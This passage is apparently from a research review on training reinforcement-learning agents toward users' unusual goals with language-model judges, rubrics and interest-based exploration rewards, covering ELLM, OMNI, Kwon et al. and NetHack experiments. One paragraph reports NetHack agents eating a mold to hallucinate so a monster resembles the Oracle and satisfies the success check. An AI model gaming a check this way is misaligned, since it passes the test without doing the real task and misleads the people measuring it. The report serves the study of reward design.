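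A judge that lacks information could decline to answer. Dong and colleagues asked the models to rate their certainty from 1 to 100 and counted 80 or more as high. When GPT-4's certainty was high, it was right about 90% of the time on the chatbot conversations and 80% on the survey questions, but this happened in only 12% and 16% of cases, respectively. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on the survey questions when its certainty was high. Offering "tie" as an answer worked poorly because the models seldom chose it.

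Letting the judge abstain when it is uncertain can hide a pull toward typical behavior without removing it. Suppose a judge is certain about offers below 40% and above 60%, where the user agrees with everyone else, and uncertain in between. If the designer drops the uncertain cases, the agent gets no reward for following the user's rule where it differs from the typical one, and keeps its initial behavior there. The designer should send those cases to the user instead. She would need to settle only a few before the judge could apply her answers to the rest.

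### Asking the user

Most possible questions are about cases where everyone agrees, so it helps to choose them carefully. Poddar and colleagues select the set of comparisons whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about the user. In their simulations, agents that adapted to a user this way did as well with half as many questions. Their reward model still beat the ordinary one when a quarter of the answers were reversed to simulate mistakes, and it became more robust with more answers.

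Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If one user in five has a minimum of 60% and the others have a minimum of 40%, asking whether a user would accept 75% yields 0 bits, because everyone would. Asking about 50% yields 0.72 bits.

This way of choosing questions is also biased against rare goals. If only one user in 50 has the 60% minimum, the question about 50% yields just 0.14 bits. A question about formal or casual wording that divides users evenly yields one bit, so the system would ask that first and might never ask about the minimum. But a wrong minimum would probably bother this user far more than the wrong tone. The designer can correct for this by multiplying the chance of each mistake by how much it would bother the user, as in the earlier calculation of when to ask.

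A simpler option is to show her the default and ask what is wrong with it: "Without further instructions, the agent will accept 45%, 50% and 55%. Should it refuse any of these?" This question covers the range where an unusual goal would appear, and it doesn't require estimating how common such goals are. If she can't name an exact minimum, yes-or-no questions can find it. If she would refuse 40% and accept 80%, five questions, each about the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow that range to 1.25 percentage points. For a goal like "stubborn", she could compare pairs of short transcripts instead.

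### A rubric for the 60% negotiator

The user's answers can now go into a rubric. The template in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and common pitfalls, and a response that leaves out an essential item is invalid. Her minimum should be essential. The table compares a vague rubric with one that marks her minimum as essential.

| Part | Vague rubric | Precise rubric |
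|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Bargains firmly (weight 3). Gets a good deal (weight 2). | Refuse if the user's share is under 60%. Accept if it is 60% or more. Any other decision earns 0. |
| Rejected default | None | Most people would accept 50% or 55%. This user knows that and prefers no deal. |
| Edge cases | None | Accept exactly 60%. If the partner says "I keep 45%", the user's share is 55%, so refuse. Subtract fees from her share first. If her share is unclear, give no score and flag the episode. |
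| Limits | None | If the money already belongs to the partner, stop and ask the designer. |
| Style | Stays polite (weight 1). | Courteous wording adds up to 0.2 to a correct decision. |

Under the vague rubric, a judge could reasonably score an agent that politely accepts 55% as firm, successful in getting a good deal, and polite, for a reward of 1. An agent that politely refuses 55% meets the firmness and politeness criteria but gets no money, so it earns 4/6, or 0.67, and the agent would learn to accept.

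The precise rubric calculates

reward = rule × (0.8 + 0.2 × courtesy)

where rule is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, and courtesy runs from 0 to 1. A curt refusal of 55% earns 0.8 and a gracious acceptance earns 0, so no amount of charm can outweigh the rule.

Code, rather than the judge, should compare the user's share with 60%. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can verify from fuzzy ones, and trains its reward model to extract a value for each verifiable criterion. Here the judge would output two facts, such as "user's share: 55%" and "decision: refused", and a line of code would apply the rule. The judge would then have little room to apply its own standard of a good deal, though it could still confuse the two parties' shares. Code can't check a goal like "stubborn" this way, so the score depends more on the rubric's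 wording.

Naming the rejected default seems sensible because it shows the judge that the odd request is deliberate. But it could also backfire by reminding the judge what most people do, or by making it refuse too much. The designer should test three versions: the vague rubric, the precise one without the sentences about most people, and the full precise one. Comparing only the first and last wouldn't show whether an improvement came from the threshold or from mentioning the default. In this test, the judge should make the whole decision without the line of code, which would hide any effect of the wording.

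Each version then scores the same 200 agreeing and 200 conflicting pairs, built as in the earlier test and not used while writing the rubrics. The results might look like this invented example:

| Rubric | Agreeing pairs | Conflicting pairs | Pull weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 95% | 60% | 0.39 |
| Precise, default not named | 97% | 90% | 0.07 |
| Precise, default named | 88% | 96% | −0.11 |

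Because every version scores the same pairs, the designer can compare two versions by counting the pairs that only one of them gets right. Suppose only the third rubric is right on 16 conflicting pairs, and only the second is right on 4. The difference of 12 is 2.7 standard errors (12/√20), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the third rubric also loses 9 points on the agreeing pairs. If its new errors are refusals of offers like 62%, it has overcorrected, and an agent trained on it would turn down deals the user wants. The designer should then use the second rubric, or reword the sentences about most people and test them on new offers.

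## Choosing exploration rewards built on human interests

A rubric can reward an agent only for behavior it has tried. An agent that can only accept or refuse soon tries both, but an agent in a larger world may never happen to do what the user wants. Designers therefore often add a second reward for exploring, and some want this reward to pull the agent toward typical behavior.

The usual exploration reward favors novelty, or situations the agent hasn't met or can't predict. This works badly where novelty is endless and mostly useless. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, give the example of a household robot that keeps finding new ways to arrange the furniture. A person would try more promising things first, so researchers ask a language model what a person would find sensible or interesting.

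### Paying the agent to follow suggestions

Du and colleagues tested their method, ELLM ("Exploring with LLMs"), in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. At each step, a program describes in words what the agent sees and carries. A language model uses this description and a list of verbs to suggest things to do, such as drinking water or attacking a cow. The program removes suggestions that the agent has already carried out in that episode. The agent then acts, and the program describes the action in a few words.

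A small language model turns this description and each suggestion into lists of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists measures how close their meanings are, and it is 1 when the texts are identical. The reward is

highest similarity between the action and any suggestion, if it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise 0

If the suggestions are "drink water" and "attack cow", an agent earns a reward of 1 for drinking water and nothing for doing something useful but unrelated.

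The agent could choose from 260 actions, many of them nonsensical, such as drinking a furnace. Of the suggestions from Codex, an OpenAI model, 64.9% were sensible and possible in the game. Another 16.4% lacked common sense, such as mining grass, but accounted for 32.4% of the rewards. With no reward from the game itself, ELLM agents unlocked about six of Crafter's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an agent rewarded for a handwritten list of sensible goals unlocked nine.

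The second test, Housekeep, requires a simulated robot to put five misplaced objects where they belong. A version of GPT-3 answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place, and the robot earned rewards for following the answers. GPT-3 recognized 88% to 94% of the wrong places but only 50% to 88% of the right ones, depending on the room. ELLM beat the other methods in three of the four rooms during this training. Its lead was largest in the two rooms where GPT-3 was best at recognizing the right places.

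Housekeep is a favorable test for this kind of reward because its correct answers come from a survey of where people think things belong. Even so, GPT-3 rejected keeping a pan in a living-room cabinet, which survey respondents had accepted. ELLM would not help a user who keeps her pans there.

### Filtering tasks by interest

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, use a language model's sense of interest to choose which tasks the agent practices. They first look for tasks that the agent is currently getting better or worse at. For each task, they track a recent success rate and a slower-moving average, both adjusted for what random play would achieve. Learning progress is

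|f(recent) − f(slower)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

The function f gives more weight to changes in the completion rate of tasks that the agent rarely completes. Progress is 0.19 if the slower average is 10% and the recent rate is 20%, but only 0.015 if they are 80% and 90%.

Learning progress alone doesn't distinguish a useful new skill from a trivial variation, such as collecting four pieces of wood instead of three. OMNI therefore adds a filter. It labels the task with the highest success rate as interesting, then uses a language model to identify which remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do that one. It repeats this until every task has a label, then multiplies the chance of practicing each boring task by 0.001.

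In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 numerical variations and 1,023 impossible tasks. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen in which GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote the success checks. The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

| Test | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress | OMNI |
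|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI did about as well as a version with handwritten labels. The Crafter result is good evidence for the filter, although spotting numerical variations is an easy test of whether it can judge which tasks are interesting. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the other two methods practiced randomly generated tasks that were often too difficult. OMNI's lead there may come from easier tasks as much as from more interesting ones.

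In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads related tasks from an archive of past successes and failures, proposes a new one, and writes code for the simulated world, the reward and the success check. In response to a second prompt, the model compares the proposal with similar tasks in the archive. The system discards the proposal if the model finds it uninteresting, and otherwise trains an agent on it.

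In one run with a simulated robot, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6. The interest check rejected only 1, so most of the selection probably happens when the model proposes tasks. A task that people rarely think of is therefore more likely never to be proposed than to be rejected, and a designer who reads only the list of rejected tasks won't notice that it's missing.

Removing either the archive or the interest prompts made the tasks less varied. However, the researchers ran each version only three times and assumed that agents would learn every task. In five more runs with real training, the full system produced more tasks that were new, solved and interesting. But a language model judged which tasks were interesting, which favors a system that selects tasks in the same way.

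### Whose interest the filter captures

Those results are dated, because much stronger models have replaced GPT-3, Codex and GPT-4. More recent work examines whether a model's interests match people's and whether an agent needs human interests at all.

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate how interesting they found math problems. Each model's average ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. Average ratings from half of the people explained 72% of the variation in the other half's averages, so the best models matched the typical view about as well as people did.

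Most of the models did not reproduce the spread of people's ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Wasserstein distance between a model's ratings and people's was 12.4 to 21.9, compared with 9.5 between two halves of the human group. Pooling several models reduced the distance to about 9.1 on problems not used to choose the pool. Pooling may therefore bring some minority interests into an agent's list of tasks, but it can't show which of them a particular user has.

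The models' interest ratings also tracked their difficulty ratings more closely than people's did. The squared correlation between the two ratings averaged 0.47 for individual people and was at least 0.9 for the reasoning models. A filter built on one of those models could drop an easy problem that a user finds fascinating.

The strongest recent evidence that people share interests comes from professional mathematics. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used features such as proof length to predict which theorems mathematicians mark as main results, put on lists or refer to by name in Mathlib, a library of computer-checked proofs. Weights fitted to the main results ranked a theorem marked as a main result above an unmarked one 78.3% of the time. Weights shared across all three kinds of choice did so 75.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the shared weights kept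 91% (25.8/28.3) of the advantage over guessing. They kept 99% for lists and 98% for names.

This is a good argument for starting from common interests. But each kind of choice combines the decisions of many people, so the figures can't show how far the rarest tastes differ. When Gangloff looked at individual authors, he found small personal tastes that held steady from one half of an author's papers to the other.

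Gangloff's results for definitions are less encouraging for an interest filter. A language model was barely better than guessing (54.9%) at picking out the definitions that Mathlib's contributors listed as most important. The amount of later work that used a definition was a better guide (67.7%). Like definitions, some of an agent's skills may look dull until they make something else possible.

Other researchers question the need for human taste. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) defines "interesting" as whatever expands what the agent can do. *MAGELLAN* (2025) relies on learning progress alone but estimates it with a language model that recognizes related goals. Its agent mastered every goal in a large set. Neither approach penalizes unpopular goals, although *MAGELLAN* still needs a goal to be in the set.

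Leaving the choice of goals to a language model without such guidance has worked less well. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent that set its own goals kept repeating tasks and was sensitive to the wording of its prompt. In earlier work by Du and colleagues, ELLM agents that could earn a reward for the same suggestion repeatedly learned a few easy goals and stopped exploring.

How designers ask about interest also matters. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), both people and models called almost every image interesting when asked yes or no, which would make their answers nearly useless as a filter. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adapting the comparisons in *Motif* to images, with GPT-4 choosing the more interesting image in each pair. In simulations, the resulting reward peaked when a robot opened a drawer or a game character picked up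 a key.

### Goals that nobody suggests

In Crafter, Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, so ELLM never rewarded it. The agent needs that pickaxe to mine stone, so the missing suggestion also blocks later steps. A wood pickaxe is an ordinary thing to make in this game, and Codex missed it because it lacked knowledge that a current model would very likely have. Better models should fix gaps like this one, but they may still leave out a goal because few people would want it.

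The words that describe the agent's behavior can also exclude a goal. One of Du and colleagues' later tasks was to plant two plants in a row, but the program describing the game could not describe a row. In another experiment, they used a model trained on human descriptions instead. When the agent chopped grass, the model described the sapling the agent had collected, so the agent never got credit for the suggestion "chop grass".

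Some goals conflict with the exploration rules themselves. Another task was to chop four trees in a row, but ELLM rewards chopping a tree only once per episode. A user who wants ten pieces of wood has the same problem with OMNI, which treats such a task as a boring repeat. If 20 tasks show equal learning progress and the filter marks one as boring, the agent practices that one about once in 19,000 episodes.

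An agent can still learn a task that the filter excludes if the task relies on ordinary skills. OMNI's agents learned roughly 68 of the Crafter variations that the filter was meant to avoid, compared with roughly 46 for agents that used learning progress alone. Practicing the 15 basic tasks seems to have taught OMNI's agents most of what they needed for variations such as "collect 3 wood". The users most at risk are therefore those whose goals require a skill that no popular task teaches.

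### Whether a later reward recovers them

Du and colleagues gave their Crafter agents seven new tasks with direct rewards. Continuing to train the old agents worked poorly for every method. Many forgot even how to move around and interact with objects, perhaps because the new rewards were much rarer than the old ones. Training a new agent and letting the old one choose half of its exploratory actions worked better. With this arrangement, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks.

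The later reward helped with some tasks more than others. ELLM agents had usually learned to place a crafting table beforehand, and they did so reliably. They usually hadn't learned to make a wood sword, so their results depended on how soon they happened to make one. Mining stone requires a pickaxe, which Codex never suggested. Every method failed at this task when only finishing it earned a reward, so the researchers had to add rewards for the intermediate steps. A reward for an unusual goal may likewise need to cover the steps that the language model left out.

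This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing suggestion, because mining stone also takes more steps than most of the other tasks. A proper ablation would train two agents that differ only in whether the pickaxe is among the suggestions, then give both the same later reward. None of the studies of ELLM, OMNI or OMNI-EPIC includes this test. They also don't use a goal that most people would find strange, so we still don't know how much an interest-based reward hinders a user with such a goal.

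### Stating the goal in the interest prompt

If the designer already knows the unusual goal, the simplest remedy is to put it in the prompt that asks for suggestions. The closest test of this is in OMNI, where Zhang and colleagues added tasks with different names but the same meaning, such as "gather wood" and "collect wood". GPT-3 labeled the duplicates boring, but the agent couldn't recognize synonyms and had to learn each one separately. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt explaining this.

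| Method | Tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress alone | 302 | 0.43 |
| OMNI, original prompt | 307 | 0.56 |
| OMNI, corrected prompt | 393 | 0.62 |
| Handwritten labels | 389 | 0.62 |

A single sentence closed the whole gap, but it gave GPT-3 a fact about the agent rather than a preference. A model may respond less fully to an unusual preference, as some judges responded less fully to criteria that contradicted common sense.

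The designer can check this before training by listing the steps the goal requires and counting how often the model suggests each step in situations where that step would help. If the model never suggests a step in 300 such situations, it probably suggests that step less than 1% of the time, and the designer should name the step in the prompt or reward it directly. With OMNI-EPIC, the designer could also include the unusual goal among the few seed tasks that start the archive.

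Gangloff proposes a more gradual approach, in which an agent starts from shared interests and adds a small adjustment for its user. A small adjustment suits most of the authors he studied, but someone with a very unusual goal would need a large one. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interest to develop flaws once a system optimizes for it, and suggest correcting it with human feedback. For an unusual goal, that feedback should come from the user.

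### Fading the reward

A designer can also use common interests early, when the agent knows nothing, and reduce their influence later. Two methods for training language models on problems with checkable answers similarly reduce other bonuses during training. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) rewards a model for staying close to expert solutions and reduces the bonus linearly to zero. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for consulting a textbook and reduces the bonus along a curve, but never below a minimum.

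Both methods give the bonus only when the final answer is correct, so the bonus can't make a wrong answer worthwhile. An exploration reward usually can't have this safeguard, because it is meant to help the agent before it has succeeded at anything. Its size therefore matters more. Suppose the 60% negotiator gets a reward of 1 for refusing an offer of 55%, but a language model rates the deal as sensible and adds a bonus of 2 for accepting it. If the bonus falls linearly to zero over 10,000 episodes, accepting gives the higher reward for the first 5,000. A permanent bonus of 0.1 would do no harm, but one above 1 would teach the agent to accept forever.

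Even after the bonus fades, the agent has to refuse an offer before it can discover that refusing now yields more reward. If it has learned to refuse only once in 10,000 offers, it has a 61% chance of never refusing a 55% offer in the remaining 5,000 episodes.

### Keeping some exploration unguided

Reserving some episodes for unguided exploration solves that problem. If the negotiator chooses at random in 5% of episodes, it will refuse about 125 of the last 5,000 offers. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses a larger share when training language-model agents, with one round of exploration for every five rounds of ordinary tasks. Its exploration reward depends on how much of the environment the agent discovers. Agents that trained only on exploring also got better at the ordinary tasks, so the time spent exploring isn't necessarily wasted.

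Choosing actions at random is much less useful when the goal takes several steps. Crafter has 260 actions, so an agent choosing at random has a 1 in 67,600 chance of picking two particular actions in a row. The agent will do better if it first uses ordinary skills to get somewhere useful and then explores freely from there.

SENSEI does roughly this. Its reward adds the interest score to a measure of how uncertain the agent is about what will happen next, and uncertainty counts for more once the interest score passes a cutoff. The agent might go to a key because GPT-4 rates keys as interesting, then experiment with it. But the agent is least encouraged to experiment in places that GPT-4 rates as uninteresting, where an unusual goal may lie. For a user with such a goal, the designer should let some of the free exploration start from those places too.

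## Training and judging agents with a requested style

Users care about how the finished agent behaves, but most of the evidence so far covers only the scorer. A few researchers have trained agents toward a requested goal or style and measured the result. The two studies closest to this question are from 2023 and used GPT-3 and Llama 2, which much stronger models have since replaced.

### Three games with GPT-3 as the judge

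Kwon and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of game. They had an exact formula for each user's goal, which they used only to check GPT-3's verdicts and the finished agents. The table shows averages over all the goals in each game and over three training runs with different random starts.

| Game | How the user gave the goal | GPT-3's labeling accuracy | Agent accuracy, GPT-3's reward | Agent accuracy, comparison reward | Agent accuracy, true reward |
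|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | Ten labeled offers, or one with an explanation | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Two-player payoff games | The name of a principle, no examples | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Negotiation over books, hats and balls | Three labeled negotiations with explanations | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

In the first and third games, the comparison reward came from a small network trained on the same examples that GPT-3 received. In the payoff games, it came from GPT-3 with no goal in the prompt.

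In the Ultimatum Game, GPT-3 received the same offers for the 30% user and the 60% user, with different labels, which makes this a well-matched comparison of a modest demand and a severe one. But the researchers didn't ask GPT-3 to judge these offers without a goal, so we don't know its default for this game or whether the 60% rule was unusual for it.

With ten labeled offers, the small network did about as well as GPT-3. GPT-3 did better when the user gave one labeled offer and a short explanation. Without the explanation, labeling accuracy fell by an average of 31.67 points and agent accuracy by 28.8, so most of the reward's lost accuracy carried over to the agent. The drop doesn't necessarily show a pull toward typical behavior, because a single example fits many possible minimums. GPT-3 could have favored a default or guessed at random among them, and average accuracy can't distinguish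 the two.

Removing the description of the game from GPT-3's prompt raised labeling accuracy by 8 points when the prompt included one explained example, but lowered it by 4.4 points when it included ten unexplained ones. Removing the description might have helped if GPT-3 relied on familiar ideas about bargaining, but Kwon and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

### Familiar games with the payoffs moved

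The payoff games were four classic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Each has two players who choose between two actions, which gives four possible outcomes. GPT-3 had to name the outcomes that satisfied a principle, such as equal payoffs or the highest total payoff. The agent then picked one outcome for both players.

The researchers also scrambled the games by attaching the payoffs to different actions. The table shows this for Chicken, with player 1's payoff first.

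| Option | Player 1 | Player 2 | Usual payoffs | Scrambled payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Action 1 | Action 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| B | Action 1 | Action 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| C | Action 2 | Action 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| D | Action 2 | Action 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Scrambling the payoffs made the question no harder in theory, because the prompt listed them all, but it lowered GPT-3's labeling accuracy for most of the principles. Stating the principle improved accuracy over the no-goal prompt by 48 points with the usual payoffs and by 36 with the scrambled ones. Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had seen these games in its training text, where each action usually has particular payoffs.

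The judge's wrong answers could show whether this explanation is right. If the goal is equal payoffs, the correct options are A and D in the usual game and B and D in the scrambled one. A judge that relies on the usual version will wrongly choose A in the scrambled game, while a confused judge will choose C as often as A. The accuracy figures don't separate these errors. Even a clear preference for A would show a pull toward the usual layout of the game, not toward what most people want.

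These games are poor evidence about defaults. Without a stated goal, GPT-3 answered almost at random (19% correct, against 12.5% for guessing), which suggests that it had no clear default here. It could therefore follow "equal payoffs" without overcoming a competing preference, which an unusual goal would require.

The agents did better than GPT-3's labels because an agent needs to find only one acceptable outcome, while GPT-3 got no credit if it named any wrong one. Agents reached 100% for total payoff and equality, and 75% for Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality (nobody can gain without someone else losing). However, agents trained with no goal in the prompt still reached 54%, only 34 points below the 88% average for agents trained with one.

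### A negotiator that tries to lose

In the negotiation game, an agent called Alice and a fixed partner called Bob divide a set of objects that they value differently. Each can earn up to 10 points, and neither earns anything without a deal. Kwon and colleagues asked for four negotiating styles. They gave GPT-3 only labeled examples with short explanations, not the definitions in the table.

| Style | Definition | Alice's average lead over Bob | Share of Alice's moves that were unique | Negotiations ending in a deal |
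|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 points | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | Gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 points | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | Gets more points than Bob | 2.92 points | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Keeps making the same proposal | 1.36 points | 52% | 82% |

The push-over is the most informative case, because few people want a negotiator to do worse than the other side. If GPT-3 had been strongly biased toward winning, it should have rewarded some of Alice's victories, making her less of a push-over. Instead, she lost by about as much as the competitive agent won, which counts against a strong pull in either direction.

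This evidence is limited, though. GPT-3's default in this game is unknown too, and a model trained to be agreeable might favor generous negotiators. Losing is easy, since Alice can accept whatever Bob asks for, and so is judging, which only requires comparing two point totals.

On average across the four styles, agents trained on GPT-3's verdicts came within 4 points of those trained on the true reward. One style could still have fallen 16 points short if the other three matched the true reward exactly. The shortfall could be even larger if it was offset by styles where agents trained on GPT-3's verdicts did better, as they sometimes did. For instance, competitive agents trained on the true reward failed to reach a deal more often, which left both sides with nothing.

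Labeling accuracy can also be misleading. For the versatile style, the small network was about as accurate as GPT-3, but it labeled 96% of negotiations "no". About 70% of the negotiations were not versatile, so a scorer that always answered "no" would be 70% accurate, but the agent would learn nothing from it. When Kwon and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with the much smaller GPT-2, labeling accuracy fell by 15 points and agent accuracy fell by 49.

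The wording of the goal mattered less than the explanations of why each example was good or bad. For the stubborn style, labeling accuracy was 0.97 with the original prompt and 0.91 when the researchers replaced "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" or the rare word "froward". It fell to 0.79 when they changed or removed the explanations. A user with an unusual style would therefore probably gain more from explaining her examples than from finding the exact word for the style.

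### Ten people judge their own agents

Kwon and colleagues also tested goals for which they had no formula. Ten people each chose a negotiating style, either one of the four above or one of their own. Four chose accommodating styles such as polite or compromising, two chose versatile, and four chose tougher styles such as ambitious. Each person picked three sample negotiations, labeled them and explained the labels. The researchers trained one agent on these examples and another on the same examples with the labels reversed.

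Each person then watched both agents in ten negotiations and rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent matched the chosen style. The agents with the right labels averaged 3.72 and those with reversed labels averaged 1.56, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

This result shows that ordinary people can steer an agent with three examples, but it is a weak test of pull toward typical behavior. Suppose a perfectly matched agent would get a 5, a typical one a 3 and an opposite one a 1. If the scorer were pulled halfway toward typical behavior (a pull weight of 0.5), the matched and opposite agents would get 4 and 2, still a large difference. The study needed a third agent, trained without a requested style. If people rated that agent at 3.5, the requested style would have added very little.

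### Steering a NetHack player

Klissarov and colleagues steered agents in NetHack, a much longer game, by changing the prompt Llama 2 used to compare the game's messages. In separate prompts, they asked Llama 2 to prefer players that collected gold, went down the dungeon or fought monsters, and each prompt ruled out the other two aims. For example, in the prompt for fighting monsters, they told Llama 2 never to prefer players that collected any gold.

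The table compares these agents with ones trained using a prompt that stated no aim. Each result is an average over five training runs.

| Request | What the researchers measured | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect gold | Gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| Go down | Dungeon level reached | +17% | 9% to 26% |
| Fight | Monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

All three requests worked. The prohibitions make the results more impressive because killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper are normally part of playing well.

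One version of the prompt gave Llama 2 general hints about good play, and the results show what it ordinarily favored. The resulting reward model gave high scores to opening doors, moving boulders, descending stairs and killing small monsters, and low scores to kicking the player's pet kitten. Agents trained on it killed their pet in about 33% of games, compared with 99% for agents trained on the game's own score, which rewards the killing.

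The request to fight weakened this preference for sparing pets. "Really attack the little dog?" was among the messages that rose furthest in the ranking. The request mentioned only combat and monsters, so the change in scores went beyond the user's words. It also went away from ordinary good play, which is the opposite of a pull toward typical behavior. But a message can rise a long way and still receive no reward, because the researchers set the lower half of all scores to zero. Counting the fighting agents' attacks on pets would show whether the change affected their behavior.

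### Why the gain for descending was small

One explanation for the 17% gain is that the ordinary reward already encouraged descending. "You descend the stairs" was near the top of its list, so the request to go down had less to add. This is more likely than that Llama 2 resisted the request.

Descending is also difficult. In separate tests, agents rewarded only for reaching the third or fourth level never got there. Deeper levels have more dangerous monsters, and this agent's judge was told to prefer players that avoided fights. The measures also differ, because a player can kill many monsters without leaving a level, while each further level is harder to reach than the last.

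The formula for the reward may have contributed too. To stop agents from repeating themselves, Klissarov and colleagues divided the score of a message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game. A second identical message therefore earns an eighth of the first one's reward, and a third earns a 27th. If every staircase produces the same message, the total reward for any number of descents is at most

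1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + … ≈ 1.2

times the reward for the first. Fighting and collecting gold suffer less from this, because the messages name the monster or the amount. Like ELLM's once-per-episode rewards, this rule works against any unusual goal that involves repetition.

### When a new wording changes the behavior

Klissarov and colleagues also reworded their prompt, keeping nearly the same meaning, and trained agents to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. These agents received the language-model reward plus a large reward for success.

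With the original prompt, the agents killed a yellow mold, ate it and began to hallucinate. Hallucination makes monsters look like other characters, and the game counted the task as complete if a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. With the reworded prompt, the agents went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle.

This result shows that wording alone can change what an agent does, at least when a task has several very different solutions. On the more open task of earning a high score, the two prompts gave similar results. Researchers who used one wording for an ordinary goal and another for an unusual goal could mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the goal. The result isn't evidence of a pull toward typical behavior, because neither prompt asked for anything unusual.

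Agents found the trick when trained on a combination of rewards, but not when trained on the reward for success alone. Whether an agent behaves strangely or not, we can't assume that the scorer favored that behavior.

### Weak styles without a language model

Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained agents on styles that programmers had written as code. No language model scored them, so any failure to adopt a style must have another cause. In their main test, an agent fought robotic animals in the video game Horizon Forbidden West. The reward was

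task reward + style weight × style reward

and the agent observed the style weights, so a player could change its style in the middle of a fight.

The researchers tested 20 styles in 57,000 battles. For most styles, the style score was the share of damage that the agent dealt in the requested way. They also trained specialists, agents that each learned only one style. The table shows the five styles that had specialists.

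| Style | Style score | Win rate | Specialist's style score | Specialist's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icestorm Boltblaster (a weapon) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Close combat | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Damage while the enemy is stunned by shock | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The agent won almost every battle with no style request, and it won fewer with most of these styles. Players can choose how many wins to give up. As the weight on close combat rose, the win rate fell from nearly 1.0 to 0.4.

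The shock style is hard because the agent must first build up enough shock to stun the enemy, then do its damage before the effect ends. The agent did less than half its damage this way, but the specialist managed only 56% and won far fewer battles. If a language model had scored the style, the agent's low share would look like strong pull toward typical behavior.

The Icestorm result shows that an agent can abandon its usual behavior almost completely when the reward is clear. With no style request, the agent did about 0.1% of its damage with the Icestorm and most of it with another weapon, the Skykiller. When asked to use the Icestorm, it did nearly all of its damage with that weapon.

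However, that took a strong reward. The researchers allowed a style weight of up to 30 for the Icestorm but only 0.3 for the Skykiller. A judge that gives a reward of 1 for any success, however unusual, makes no such adjustment, so an agent could keep its usual behavior even if every verdict were correct.

Capobianco and colleagues also trained agents for the racing game Gran Turismo. Saving fuel or tires let the car go up to 60% longer before a pit stop but made each lap two to three seconds slower. A user who asks for an unusual driving style should expect some similar loss of performance with any reward.

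### Language models in other roles

A language model can also adjust a coded reward instead of judging behavior directly. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 set the reward weights for speed, staying on the road and two other features of a racing car's behavior. After each round of training, o3 received statistics about the agent and revised the weights. The share of successful laps rose from 12.4% to 80.4% over five revisions.

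A human expert reached 93.6% success with the same information, but success fell to 26% when the expert doubled the penalty for leaving the road. Changing one number can therefore change behavior greatly, even when the goal stays the same.

In their prompt, Afonso and colleagues told o3 that it might have to "go against intuition" and, if the user wanted collisions, reward them instead of penalizing them. But they tested only the ordinary goal of driving fast without leaving the track. A user who wanted collisions would have been a much better test of whether rewards pull unusual goals toward typical behavior.

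Language models can also have strong defaults when they choose tactics. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (Nair and Karim, 2026), the small model Mistral 7B directed a squad of five game characters. Every five seconds, it chose whether they should surround the opponent, attack, flank or retreat. It chose "surround" in 83.8% of 2,430 decisions, and the share was about the same for all three types of opponent.

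This preference raised the squad's win rate from 11% to 24% against an opponent that kept changing tactics. Against an opponent that simply charged, the win rate stayed at 8% and the battles became shorter. The prompt didn't name the type of opponent, and no user had asked for a particular tactic, so Mistral wasn't ignoring a stated goal. Nair and Karim point out that a squad with a permanent order to surround the opponent might have done just as well.

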